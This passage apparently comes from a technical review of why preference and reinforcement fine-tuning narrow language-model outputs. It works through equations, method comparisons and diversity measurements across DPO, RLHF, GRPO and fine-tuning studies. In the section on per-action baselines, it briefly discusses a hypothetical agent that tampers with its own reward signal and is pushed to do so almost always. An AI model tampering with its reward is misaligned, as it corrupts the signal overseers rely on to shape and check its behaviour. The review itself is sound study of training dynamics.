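The remedy clearly increased variety without lowering accuracy on a single attempt. However, the model didn't solve more problems when given 50 attempts, where one would expect a wider range of approaches to help most.

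Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that writes the training responses with the latest parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and on ordinary user requests. On mathematics, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution fell substantially in every run that used new responses, with both DPO and GRPO. It fell less on ordinary requests, where a reward model gave graded scores instead of marking answers right or wrong.

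Entropy didn't appear to fall when the model trained on a fixed set of responses, but this comparison is unreliable. Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy on the training responses, which in that run came from the starting model, so they could have missed a fall in the entropy of the trained model's own output. Low next-token entropy also doesn't show which kind of variety the model lost.

Avoiding new responses to preserve variety would make the model perform worse. Online DPO solved 58.7% of Math500 problems, compared with 53.7% for DPO on a fixed set of responses. On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, GPT-4 preferred online DPO's answers to the benchmark's baseline 83% of the time, compared with 53% for DPO on fixed responses. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried adding a reward for entropy to the mathematics training, but found it hard to keep entropy stable.

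When they kept the reference policy fixed during online DPO on mathematics and trained faster, responses were more likely to become extremely short, and accuracy fell as responses shortened. They suspect that the model's mix of very short and very long responses contributed to this. This result runs against the simple theory, in which a fixed reference policy is the safer choice.

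## How a reward-maximising agent concentrates, and how it differs

Repeated rounds with a moving reference policy act like a steadily weaker KL penalty. Removing the penalty altogether leaves the classical reinforcement learning agent, which maximises only expected reward. This agent and a model trained with DPO can each end up always giving the same response, but often for different reasons, so a remedy for one may do little for the other.

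### The optimal policy without a penalty

The classical agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

Moving probability from a lower-reward response to a higher-reward one always increases this sum. If one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy therefore gives it probability one, however small its lead. The reward for "Ash" is only 0.08 higher than the reward for "Smoke", but the agent would never suggest "Smoke".

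*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* starts from the same observation and concludes that reinforcement learning is a poor formal framework for fine-tuning language models. It also describes collapse under pure reward maximisation as unavoidable, which is too strong when several responses tie for the highest reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that when a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, every policy that gives only correct responses is optimal. A policy that repeats one correct answer and a policy that gives a hundred correct answers equally often both have an expected reward of 1. The objective doesn't favour either, so the training process determines which one the agent learns.

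### Growth of the odds during training

In the simplest idealised update, the logit of each response rises in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The average is the same for every response, so it cancels from the log odds:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=r(y_1)-r(y_2)$$

The log odds grow in proportion to the reward gap and to time, and the odds themselves grow exponentially. If training starts from $\pi_0$, the policy at time $t$ is

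$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

This is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\pi_0$ as the reference policy and $\beta=1/t$, so the unpenalised agent passes through the penalised optimum for every value of $\beta$ on its way to collapse. Under this update, stopping at $t=10$ without a penalty produces the same policy as training to completion with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$.

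Researchers call this update the natural policy gradient. The ordinary policy gradient has an extra factor, because a response contributes to the update only when the policy samples it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the consequence for a policy with one free logit per outcome. With $A(y)$ as the advantage, each logit rises at the rate $\pi(y)A(y)$, so

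$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\pi(y_1)A(y_1)-\pi(y_2)A(y_2)$$

Their abstract describes the log odds as growing linearly in the reward difference, which fits the natural gradient but not this equation. The distinction matters for the speed of collapse. With two responses and a reward gap of $\Delta$, the right-hand side equals $2\,\pi(y_1)\,\pi(y_2)\,\Delta$, which shrinks as the worse response becomes rare. Starting from even odds, the log odds $L$ satisfy

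$$\sinh L+L=\Delta\,t$$

Once $L$ is large, the odds are about $2\Delta t$, so they grow linearly with time instead of exponentially. The table gives the training needed to reach two levels of odds from an even start, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The DPO figures come from the exact equation for the margin on a single labelled pair.

| Update | 100 to 1 | A million to 1 |
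|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient, reward gap of 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary policy gradient, reward gap of 1 | 55 | 500,014 |
| DPO on one label, $\beta=0.1$ | 52 | 218 |

DPO reaches million-to-one odds more than 2,000 times sooner than the ordinary reward-maximising agent, although DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty and the agent has none. The ratio depends on the scale of the rewards, since a reward gap of 10 would make the agent ten times as fast. It also depends on using plain gradient descent with free logits. Still, an agent doesn't always collapse faster without a penalty.

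Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds with or without entropy bonuses (rewards for spreading probability) or KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding either one changes the objective. With finite rewards and a KL penalty, the optimal odds are finite, so their argument that collapse is inevitable doesn't carry over to RLHF. They acknowledge that a penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse, but argue that it needs careful tuning to do so.

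### How training breaks ties

Under the natural gradient, two responses with equal rewards keep their starting odds. Under the ordinary gradient they don't, because their shared advantage $A$ enters with different weights:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=A\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

While worse responses remain, $A$ is positive and the more common of the two good responses pulls further ahead. As the worse responses disappear, $A$ shrinks and the process slows. Suppose two correct answers start at 40% and 30%, and a wrong answer has the remaining 30%. With exact gradients, the odds between the correct answers rise from 1.3 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1 by the time the policy is right 99% of the time, and to about 15 to 1 when it is right 99.99% of the time. The process ends in collapse, but if training stopped at 99% accuracy, the policy would still produce both answers often.

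Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes ties less stable. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the two correct answers start out equally likely, one will usually appear more often in the first group by chance. That answer then gets the larger total update and is more likely to appear in the next group.

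Lochab and colleagues tested this with a policy over 20 tokens, three of them correct, and no KL penalty. When the correct tokens started equally likely, one of them came to dominate in each of the five runs. The first token did so in three runs, and the other two did so in one each. When the starting ratio was 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the token that was most likely at the start dominated every time. After 300 steps, the entropy among correct tokens in these runs was 32% of its maximum, which would give the dominant token roughly 90% of the probability on correct tokens. With a starting ratio of 4 to 2 to 1, the entropy was 16% of its maximum, which would give the dominant token roughly 96%.

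GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably speeds this up. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.26 with the division and 0.06 without it, so the division keeps the signal from fading as quickly as accuracy rises. But the division can't be the whole cause, because *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports the same pattern under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits it. On a graph-colouring problem with six valid answers, the policy became more accurate while its correct outputs concentrated on one of the six.

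Lochab and colleagues describe the loss of a rare answer as irreversible once its probability is far below one divided by the group size. With groups of 16, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in 1.6% of groups. It could in principle recover if it is sampled, but most groups don't contain it, and updates from those groups usually make it rarer still by raising the probability of other correct answers.

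### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor $\pi(y)$ by dividing each response's reward by the response's current probability. With $R$ as the sum of the rewards of all possible responses, the logit of $y$ then changes at the rate

$$r(y)-\pi(y)\,R$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the more common one now loses probability relative to the other until they are equally likely. The changes stop when $\pi(y)=r(y)/R$, where each response's probability is proportional to its reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that exact updates reach this policy from any starting policy that gives every response some probability, provided that no reward is negative and at least one is positive.

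Inverse probability scaling fits the policy to a chosen distribution instead of maximising reward, although the paper presents it as a correction to the objective. The expected value of $r(y)/\pi(y)$ is $R$ for every policy that gives all responses some probability, so the scaled objective can't favour one such policy over another. The method works because it treats the probability in the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. The quantity that falls in the paper's convergence proof is, apart from a constant, the forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional target to the policy.

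That target also depends on where the reward scale is zero, which the Bradley–Terry model does not fix. In the three-response example, setting the reward of $c$ to zero makes the rewards 1.79, 1.10 and 0, and the target probabilities 0.62, 0.38 and 0. Adding 10 to every reward changes the target to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, although people's preferences are the same. Exponentiating the rewards before scaling them to sum to one would avoid the problem and give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the preference-proportional policy. The choice of zero is less of a problem for tasks with checkable answers, where incorrect responses receive zero reward.

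In practice, the algorithm estimates a response's probability from its share of the sampled group, with a floor to prevent extreme weights. This requires a rule for when two responses count as the same outcome. If every distinct string were its own outcome, nearly all long answers in a group would have the same share, and the scaling would favour none of them. The method doesn't apply directly to algorithms such as PPO, which evaluate responses using a separately learned value estimate.

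Sinha and colleagues added the scaling to GRPO and trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open language model, on three tasks from the HypoSpace benchmark, where each problem has a known, finite set of valid answers. The tasks were to propose causal graphs that fit the results of interventions, block structures that match a view from above, and logical expressions that fit partial data. The table shows the share of valid answers that the trained models found, averaged over five runs. FlowRL is an existing method that also aims to match the distribution of rewards.

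| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but their size depends on the settings. On causal graphs, 15 combinations of group size and floor gave scores from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the table shows the highest. With a floor of 0.2, the score fell from 43.9% to 25.6% when the group size rose from 16 to 32, then recovered to 42.2% at 64. All 15 scores beat GRPO's 16.0%, so the improvement looks reliable, though a gain of 28 points may not be typical.

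A smaller experiment tests ties directly. An agent moves through a grid to one of two endpoints with the same reward, and 35 paths lead to the first but only 7 to the second. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus, the agent reached both endpoints early in training but ended up going to the first almost every time. If it had chosen all 42 paths equally often, it would have reached the first endpoint only 83% of the time, so the number of paths alone doesn't explain the result. With the scaling, which counts endpoints rather than paths, the agent kept visiting both endpoints about equally often but used only a few of the paths to each.

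Results on other tasks were more mixed. On a two-dimensional grid, the scaling reduced the distance between the agent's distribution and the target from 0.028 to 0.003, but in four dimensions it reduced the distance only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. In drug design, replacing REINVENT's learning algorithm with one that used the scaling raised the number of unique molecules above a reward threshold from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task and from 1 to 1,478 on a stricter one. That count rises with quality as well as variety. If most molecules in a batch were already distinct, the scaling would mainly have multiplied all rewards by a similar factor, so other differences between the algorithms may explain some of the gain.

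### A baseline for each action

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had earlier proposed a different change to the learning signal. In their post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, they consider a model that completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, its current estimate of the reward from this prompt, from the reward received and adds the difference to the logit of the chosen word. In their example, the baseline starts at zero and after that equals the last reward.

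| Episode | Word chosen | Reward minus baseline | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | party | 0 | 82% |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | 88% |

Every switch between the words widens the gap by 0.5. Sampling "party" lowers the baseline, so the reward for the next "wedding" exceeds it and the update raises the probability of "wedding" again, although the model has learned nothing new about that word. As the number of episodes grows without limit, the probability of "wedding" approaches one.

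Turner and Einhorn replace the shared baseline with a separate one for each word. The first time the model outputs "wedding", the word's logit rises by 1 and its baseline becomes 1, so later outputs of the word add nothing. "Party" gains 0.5 once in the same way, and the probability of "wedding" settles at about 62%. In another example, cookies earn 11 and pizza earns 10. Training converges to 73% cookies and 27% pizza, whereas the ordinary method would end up choosing cookies every time.

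With exact rewards, the new rule stops at a policy proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)}$. This is the optimum of RLHF at $\beta=1$ with the starting policy as the reference, so in this simple setting the changed baseline has the same effect as a KL penalty. The new rule can also concentrate probability just as much. Turner and Einhorn consider an agent that starts with a 1% chance of eating pizza, for a reward of 10, and a 99% chance of tampering with its own reward signal, for a reward of 100. They put the final probability of tampering at 99.98%, but their rule gives odds of about $10^{41}$ to 1 in favour of tampering, so in practice the agent would never eat pizza.

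One commenter attributed the collapse to too little exploration, not to the oscillating baseline. The commenter argued that the true advantage is correct and stable, and that the oscillation comes from a moving average with a constant learning rate. Turner answered that his rule converges even with a constant learning rate, so the oscillation did cause the collapse in his example.

The arithmetic supports the commenter's point about the baseline. If "wedding" has probability $p$ and $p$ changes slowly, each kind of switch occurs with probability $p(1-p)$ per episode, so the log odds rise by $p(1-p)$ on average. The average rise is the same if the exact average reward replaces the oscillating baseline. Removing the oscillation would therefore make training less noisy but wouldn't prevent collapse. Turner and Einhorn's rule works because each word's updates stop once its own reward is known.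 Greater exploration alone wouldn't change the optimum, since an agent that knew both rewards exactly would still choose "wedding" every time.

The same commenter questioned whether collapse is always a fault. Given a choice between ice cream and a slap in the face, an agent that has learned which is better should choose ice cream nearly every time. Turner replied that he regards reward as a tool for shaping how a model makes decisions, not as a statement of what is best, so a finite amount of reinforcement can be enough. This seems reasonable as a view of training, but it leaves open how often a user should get the worse option. A user could often get the worse of two cat names, but should almost never get the slap. A rule based only on rewards can make that distinction only if the rewards are suitably scaled.

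Einhorn tested the new rule on a small network that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting, and PPO learned it immediately. With the new rule, the network at first alternated with high probability, then drifted slowly towards a mixed strategy. The results varied between trials and with details of the implementation. Turner and Einhorn suspect that the network was heading for equal probabilities regardless of the rewards, which would mean it was losing what it had learned. They also planned to compare the methods on pretrained language models, but the models failed to learn the text adventure games chosen for the test. Turner added in a footnote that, because of later evidence, he thinks RLHF is less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he believed when he wrote the post.

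### Point-by-point comparison with DPO

DPO trains on comparisons already collected, whereas the classical agent tries responses and learns from their rewards. The table assumes exact optimisation unless it mentions sampling.

| | Reward maximiser without a penalty | DPO on fixed comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| What training optimises | Expected reward of the policy's responses | Fit to the comparisons |
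| Whether a finite reward gap gives one response probability one | Yes, however small the gap | No, that takes an infinite implied gap, as when labels on a pair are unanimous |
| Effect of $\beta$ | None, since there is no penalty | With mixed labels, sets how strongly the optimum exaggerates preferences; with unanimous labels, changes only the speed |
| Whether training scores the policy's own samples | Yes | No |
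| Tied responses | Any mixture is optimal, and sampling noise can pick a winner | Evenly split labels preserve the reference policy's odds; a single label picks a winner |
| Responses missing from the data | Receive a reward if the policy samples them | Receive no score, and their probability depends on shared parameters |
| Finite stopping point | None when rewards differ | Exists when labels are mixed and link all the responses |

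The treatment of ties shows the difference most clearly. If a share $p$ of labels favours the first response in a pair, gradient descent on the DPO loss pushes the margin $m$ in proportion to

$$p-\sigma(\beta m)$$

With an even split, this is negative when $m$ is above zero and positive when it is below, so a chance lead for either response shrinks. Maximising expected reward doesn't pull tied responses back together. DPO's data are fixed, so they include a response just as often even when the policy has almost stopped giving it. With one free logit per response, the DPO update has no factor of $\pi(y)$, so the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe doesn't arise. Responses share parameters in a language model, which complicates this, and repeated rounds of training on the policy's own samples restore the loop.

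With only a single label to train on, DPO can lose its advantage and do worse than a reward maximiser given the true rewards. The reward maximiser always suggests "Ash", the more popular name, while DPO may settle on "Smoke" because one labeller picked it. A reward maximiser would make the same mistake if it learned its rewards from the same label.

### The explicit reward model as a brake

RLHF lies between the classical agent and DPO. It scores responses that the policy generates during training, as the agent does, but it starts from comparisons like DPO, and its objective has a KL penalty. In practice, it differs from DPO because it trains a reward model first.

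A reward model trained to completion on unanimous labels would also have infinite reward gaps. Azar and colleagues point out that in practice engineers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. The policy then optimises finite rewards, so the KL penalty still has some effect. They argue that DPO loses this regularisation by skipping the reward model.

Having two stages also lets engineers control the reward model and the policy separately. They can stop training the reward model while the gaps between its rewards are still moderate. However long they then train the policy, the optimal policy's odds of one response over another will still be finite. In DPO, one training run determines both how large the gaps between implied rewards become and how far the policy moves.

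Finite rewards can still be too large to preserve variety. At $\beta=0.1$, even a reward gap of 1 multiplies the reference odds by about 22,000, so the less popular response keeps much probability only if the reward model is heavily underfitted or $\beta$ is well above 0.1.

RLHF measures its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty, unlike the DPO loss, also restrains responses outside the training pairs. The "Gregory" policy raised that name's probability from 1% to 98%, so at $\beta=0.1$ every "Gregory" would receive a penalty of $0.1\times\log 98$, or 0.46. RLHF would favour such a policy only if the reward model overrated "Gregory" by a comparable amount.

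Sampling from the policy has drawbacks too. It exposes the reward model to text unlike its training data, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors on that text. It also brings back the sampling noise that pushes the policy towards one of several equally rewarded responses. In the test by GX-Chen and colleagues with two equally rewarded numbers, nearly every run ended up producing only one of them, even though the objective included a KL penalty.

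### When the contrast disappears

RLHF and DPO have the same optimum when they use the same finite rewards and the same $\beta$, so under exact optimisation, RLHF's separate reward model and its sampling from the policy make no difference to the result. If an RLHF model and a DPO model trained on the same comparisons produce responses that differ in variety, then their rewards or penalty strengths must differ, the comparisons must not determine the whole policy, or at least one model must not have reached its optimum.

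In the three-response example at $\beta=0.1$, a user would also struggle to tell this shared optimum from the policy of an agent with no penalty. The two policies still differ noticeably when responses are nearly tied. With finite rewards that match people's preferences, RLHF and DPO would suggest "Smoke" fairly often, while the agent with no penalty would never suggest it.

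## Diversity measured in trained models

In theory, DPO at ordinary settings concentrates nearly all the probability on one response unless people's preferences are almost evenly divided. Researchers have found large drops in diversity in trained models, but much of the drop often comes from supervised fine-tuning, before DPO starts. Few experiments isolate the effect of the DPO loss.

### Measures of variety

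The entropy of a policy for one prompt is $-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$. It is zero when the policy always gives the same response and highest when it gives all responses equally often. The collision probability, $\sum_y\pi(y)^2$, is the chance that two independent responses to the prompt are the same. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) subtracts the collision probability of a target distribution, such as the answers of a group of people, from the model's and calls the result the collision gap. The gap is positive when the model repeats itself more than the target does and negative when it repeats itself less.

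The table applies these measures to the three-response example with a uniform reference policy. The preference-proportional policy is the target for the collision gap.

| Policy | Entropy | Collision probability | Collision gap | Average number of different responses in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference | 1.10 | 0.33 | −0.13 | 2.9 |
| Preference-proportional | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0 | 2.6 |
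| DPO optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| DPO optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.0 |

A policy can have a gap of zero without matching people's preferences. For example, a policy that gave $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would have a gap of zero, although it would usually give the least popular response.

These measures suit short answers such as cat names. Two long responses almost never match word for word, so the collision probability is close to zero even for a model that always gives the same advice. Some researchers average the entropy of the next token instead, but this also counts different wordings of the same idea as variety.

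Counts of distinct phrases can also miss a loss of variety in meaning. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is the number of different runs of one to five words in a set of responses, relative to the number that random draws would produce. Researchers measure variety of meaning by using a network to turn each response into a vector, then averaging the cosine distance between pairs of vectors. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used both measures on short stories from Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Stories from one of the fully trained versions had more varied wording than the base model's (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but were more similar in meaning (the average distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

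Measuring how far apart responses are in meaning can miss disagreement. "Raise the minimum wage" and "don't raise the minimum wage" may have similar vectors because they are about the same topic. Another measure uses a classifier to estimate whether one response implies or contradicts another. But contradictions can come from incoherence as well as from a range of views, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which they found.

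Other measures count kinds of response. The Vendi score converts the similarities between responses into an effective number of kinds. If sixteen responses form two unrelated groups of identical answers, an even split scores 2 and a 15-to-1 split scores 1.26. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler count. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), the model answers each prompt ten times, a classifier groups equivalent answers, and the novelty score is the number of groups. This count ignores how often each answer occurs, so 9-to-1 and 5-to-5 splits score the same. A nonsensical answer can also count as a new group, which is why the benchmark scores quality too.

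On questions with known answers, researchers can test a model's calibration, meaning whether its confidence matches how often it is correct. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and compares the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. A model that is right 60% of the time when it is 90% confident has an error of 0.3 in that group. For questions of opinion, researchers can compare the model's probabilities with survey responses instead. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses a hypothetical question about income inequality on which people split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% between four answers. A calibrated model would give the answers in those proportions. But calibration on multiple-choice answers doesn't measure the variety of longer text.

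All these results depend on the sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/0.6, so odds of 4 to 1 become about 10 to 1. Other studies used a temperature of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, so their absolute scores aren't comparable with those of Karouzos and colleagues.

### Why scores for single responses miss collapse

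Like a win rate, an average of scores for single responses is the same whether a model repeats one good answer or gives several equally good ones. If one answer scores slightly higher than the others, collapse onto that answer raises the average.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how mode collapse can mislead engineers during reinforcement learning. The reward improves, the KL divergence stabilises, and each response they inspect looks good. A language model judge can detect some of the collapse, but only if someone has it compare several responses and asks about their variety.

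For example, two fully trained versions of Olmo 3 each won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model. Over the same training, the effective number of kinds of story in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

### One model trained with different losses

Slocum and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that keep the starting model, the data and $\beta$ the same and change only the loss. They start from the fact that the KL penalty has two parts:

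$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta H(\pi)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The first part rewards entropy, $H(\pi)$. The second penalises responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, which changes the loss on a pair to

$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

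When $\alpha=\beta$, this is the DPO loss. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for 5,000 steps on Anthropic's dialogues, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha$ between 1 and 11 times as large. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. Raising $\alpha$ steadily increased the distance in meaning and the logical disagreement between responses, though quality eventually fell. Ratings of content variety changed less and fell at the highest values of $\alpha$.

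This is good evidence that the loss affects variety, but it doesn't measure how much variety DPO removed. The optimum of the new loss is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ also flattens the reference policy. Suppose people like two responses equally and the reference policy produces one 100 times as often as the other. DPO's optimum keeps those odds, while doubling $\alpha$ reduces them to 10 to 1. The new loss can therefore add variety the starting model never had, as well as reduce DPO's exaggeration of preferences.

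The calibration test by Slocum and colleagues does compare DPO with its starting model. They used DPO to train a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, TruthfulQA and MMLU, the DPO model had clearly worse calibration than the starting model. Raising $\alpha$ made calibration better than the starting model's, with similar accuracy. DPO therefore made this model overconfident, which fits the theory. However, each answer was a single letter with one correct choice, so the test doesn't show that the model's longer responses became less varied.

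On mathematics problems, concentration helped single attempts at easy problems but hurt repeated attempts at hard ones. With 128 attempts per problem, 30% to 40% of final solutions repeated an earlier one. On hard problems from GSM8K, the DPO model found a correct solution within 128 attempts 49% of the time, compared with 58% when $\alpha$ was 1.1 times $\beta$. The same change reduced the share of single attempts that succeeded on easy problems from 34% to 24%. Sampling from the DPO model at a temperature of 1.1 raised the result on hard problems to 54%, which is about half of the gain, without retraining. The hard problems were only part of a set of 200, so differences of a few points may be noise.

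Slocum and colleagues didn't vary $\beta$ in these comparisons, so they didn't test how quickly variety falls as the penalty weakens. They also didn't measure how many people preferred each sampled response. A direct test of the exponent $1/\beta$ would require doing both.

### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning

Some developers release a copy of an open model after each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage the variety of responses falls. However, the stages use different data, so a fall during DPO could come from the comparison data as well as from the DPO loss.

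*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the training stages of two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. DPO reduced variety much more than supervised fine-tuning did. The newer model's last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. That stage had little effect on variety.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used a different measure on OLMo-2-7B, based on how unlikely a language model rates each new response, given the earlier ones. On two sets of prompts, variety fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO and again after RLVR. All three falls were statistically significant, but a significant fall can be small, so this doesn't contradict the finding that RLVR had little effect.

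Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 through training, using 15 tasks that ranged from summarisation to questions about contested values. The "Think" version reasons at length before it answers, and learned to do so from 2.3 million examples written by two other language models. The "Instruct" version answers directly and learned from a broader mix of sources. The table gives the change in average distance in meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

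| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's small effect in the Think version to how little variety was left to remove. That is probably only part of the explanation, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining variety in the Think version (about 11%) than in the Instruct version (37%). The two versions were also trained on different comparisons, which might account for some of the gap.

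The Instruct figures also need caution because the Instruct version's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think version, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning. For a typical task, this second round restored 40% of the variety the first had removed. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore widen the range of a model's responses as well as narrow it, depending on the data and where the model starts.

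Some of the loss of variety is desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss remained on six tasks with checkable answers when they compared only correct responses. About 83% remained on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. Losing variety among correct answers matters for methods that sample repeatedly. Two versions of the model solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems in one attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 15 percentage points for the version with twice as much variety among its correct answers, and 7 points for the other.

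Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, although their training had no KL penalty. But they had also learned less, which weakens the result as evidence against the theory that maximising reward causes collapse. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for the Think version, and their stories were no better than the base model's.

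Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, attribute most of the narrowing to training before DPO. They tested two Tülu 3 and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Each model answered every request 50 times after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly.

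This conflicts with the larger effect of DPO in *Mind the Gap*, but the studies used different models, prompts and measures. Fortier and colleagues also chose requests known to produce similar answers, so DPO may have had little room to increase the similarity. Their comparison of stages leaves out the base models, which need different prompts, so it can't establish how much supervised fine-tuning added to the similarity.

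### The dispute over RLHF

The argument about which stage causes collapse is older than DPO. In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus published a widely read post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, that kept giving nearly the same answers. Janus blamed RLHF, but OpenAI had instead trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model responses that people had rated highly.

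The correction clears reinforcement learning in this case, but it doesn't clear human preferences. Suppose engineers sample responses from a model, keep those that a rater gives the top mark, and fine-tune the model on them. If $q(y)$ is the chance that response $y$ gets the top mark, the kept responses follow a distribution proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y)$$

This has the same form as the penalised optimum, with $q(y)$ in place of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The effect is usually much milder than with DPO at $\beta=0.1$. If one response gets the top mark 40% of the time and another 20%, one round of selection only doubles the odds of the first relative to the second.

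The post was wrong about one model, but RLHF can reduce variety. Kirk and colleagues provided better evidence of this in 2023 by measuring variety with several responses per prompt. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the results, RLHF made responses more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts.

### Narrowing without comparisons

Several experiments confirm that supervised fine-tuning alone can concentrate a model's output. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) tested a model on 500 mathematics problems after each of three amounts of supervised fine-tuning.

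| Amount of fine-tuning | Training loss | Next-token entropy | Solved in one attempt | Solved within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Excessive | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Fine-tuning reduced entropy by more than 90% without any comparisons or rewards. Between light and moderate fine-tuning, the model solved more problems within several attempts, so the entropy lost at first was mostly unhelpful variation. Only excessive fine-tuning reduced the number of problems the model could solve with repeated attempts.

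Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates a preferred answer or brings out one the base model already favours. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the 30 covered the five test topics or used the comparisons they expected the model to favour. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each test topic. For four of the five topics, one comparison was still clearly the most common, such as comparing time to a river.

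They next added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model wrote after training. When it used the model's sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1% to 12%. The model never learned odd comparisons with food, such as time with a sandwich.

Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but can't introduce it. The claim that it can't introduce convergence is too strong, because in a further test the model learned the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies. They also trained for 15 passes over a small dataset, and long fine-tuning can make a model more concentrated. Their tests on base models are more persuasive. Prompting alone made those models converge on preferred answers, much as a fine-tuned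 model does.

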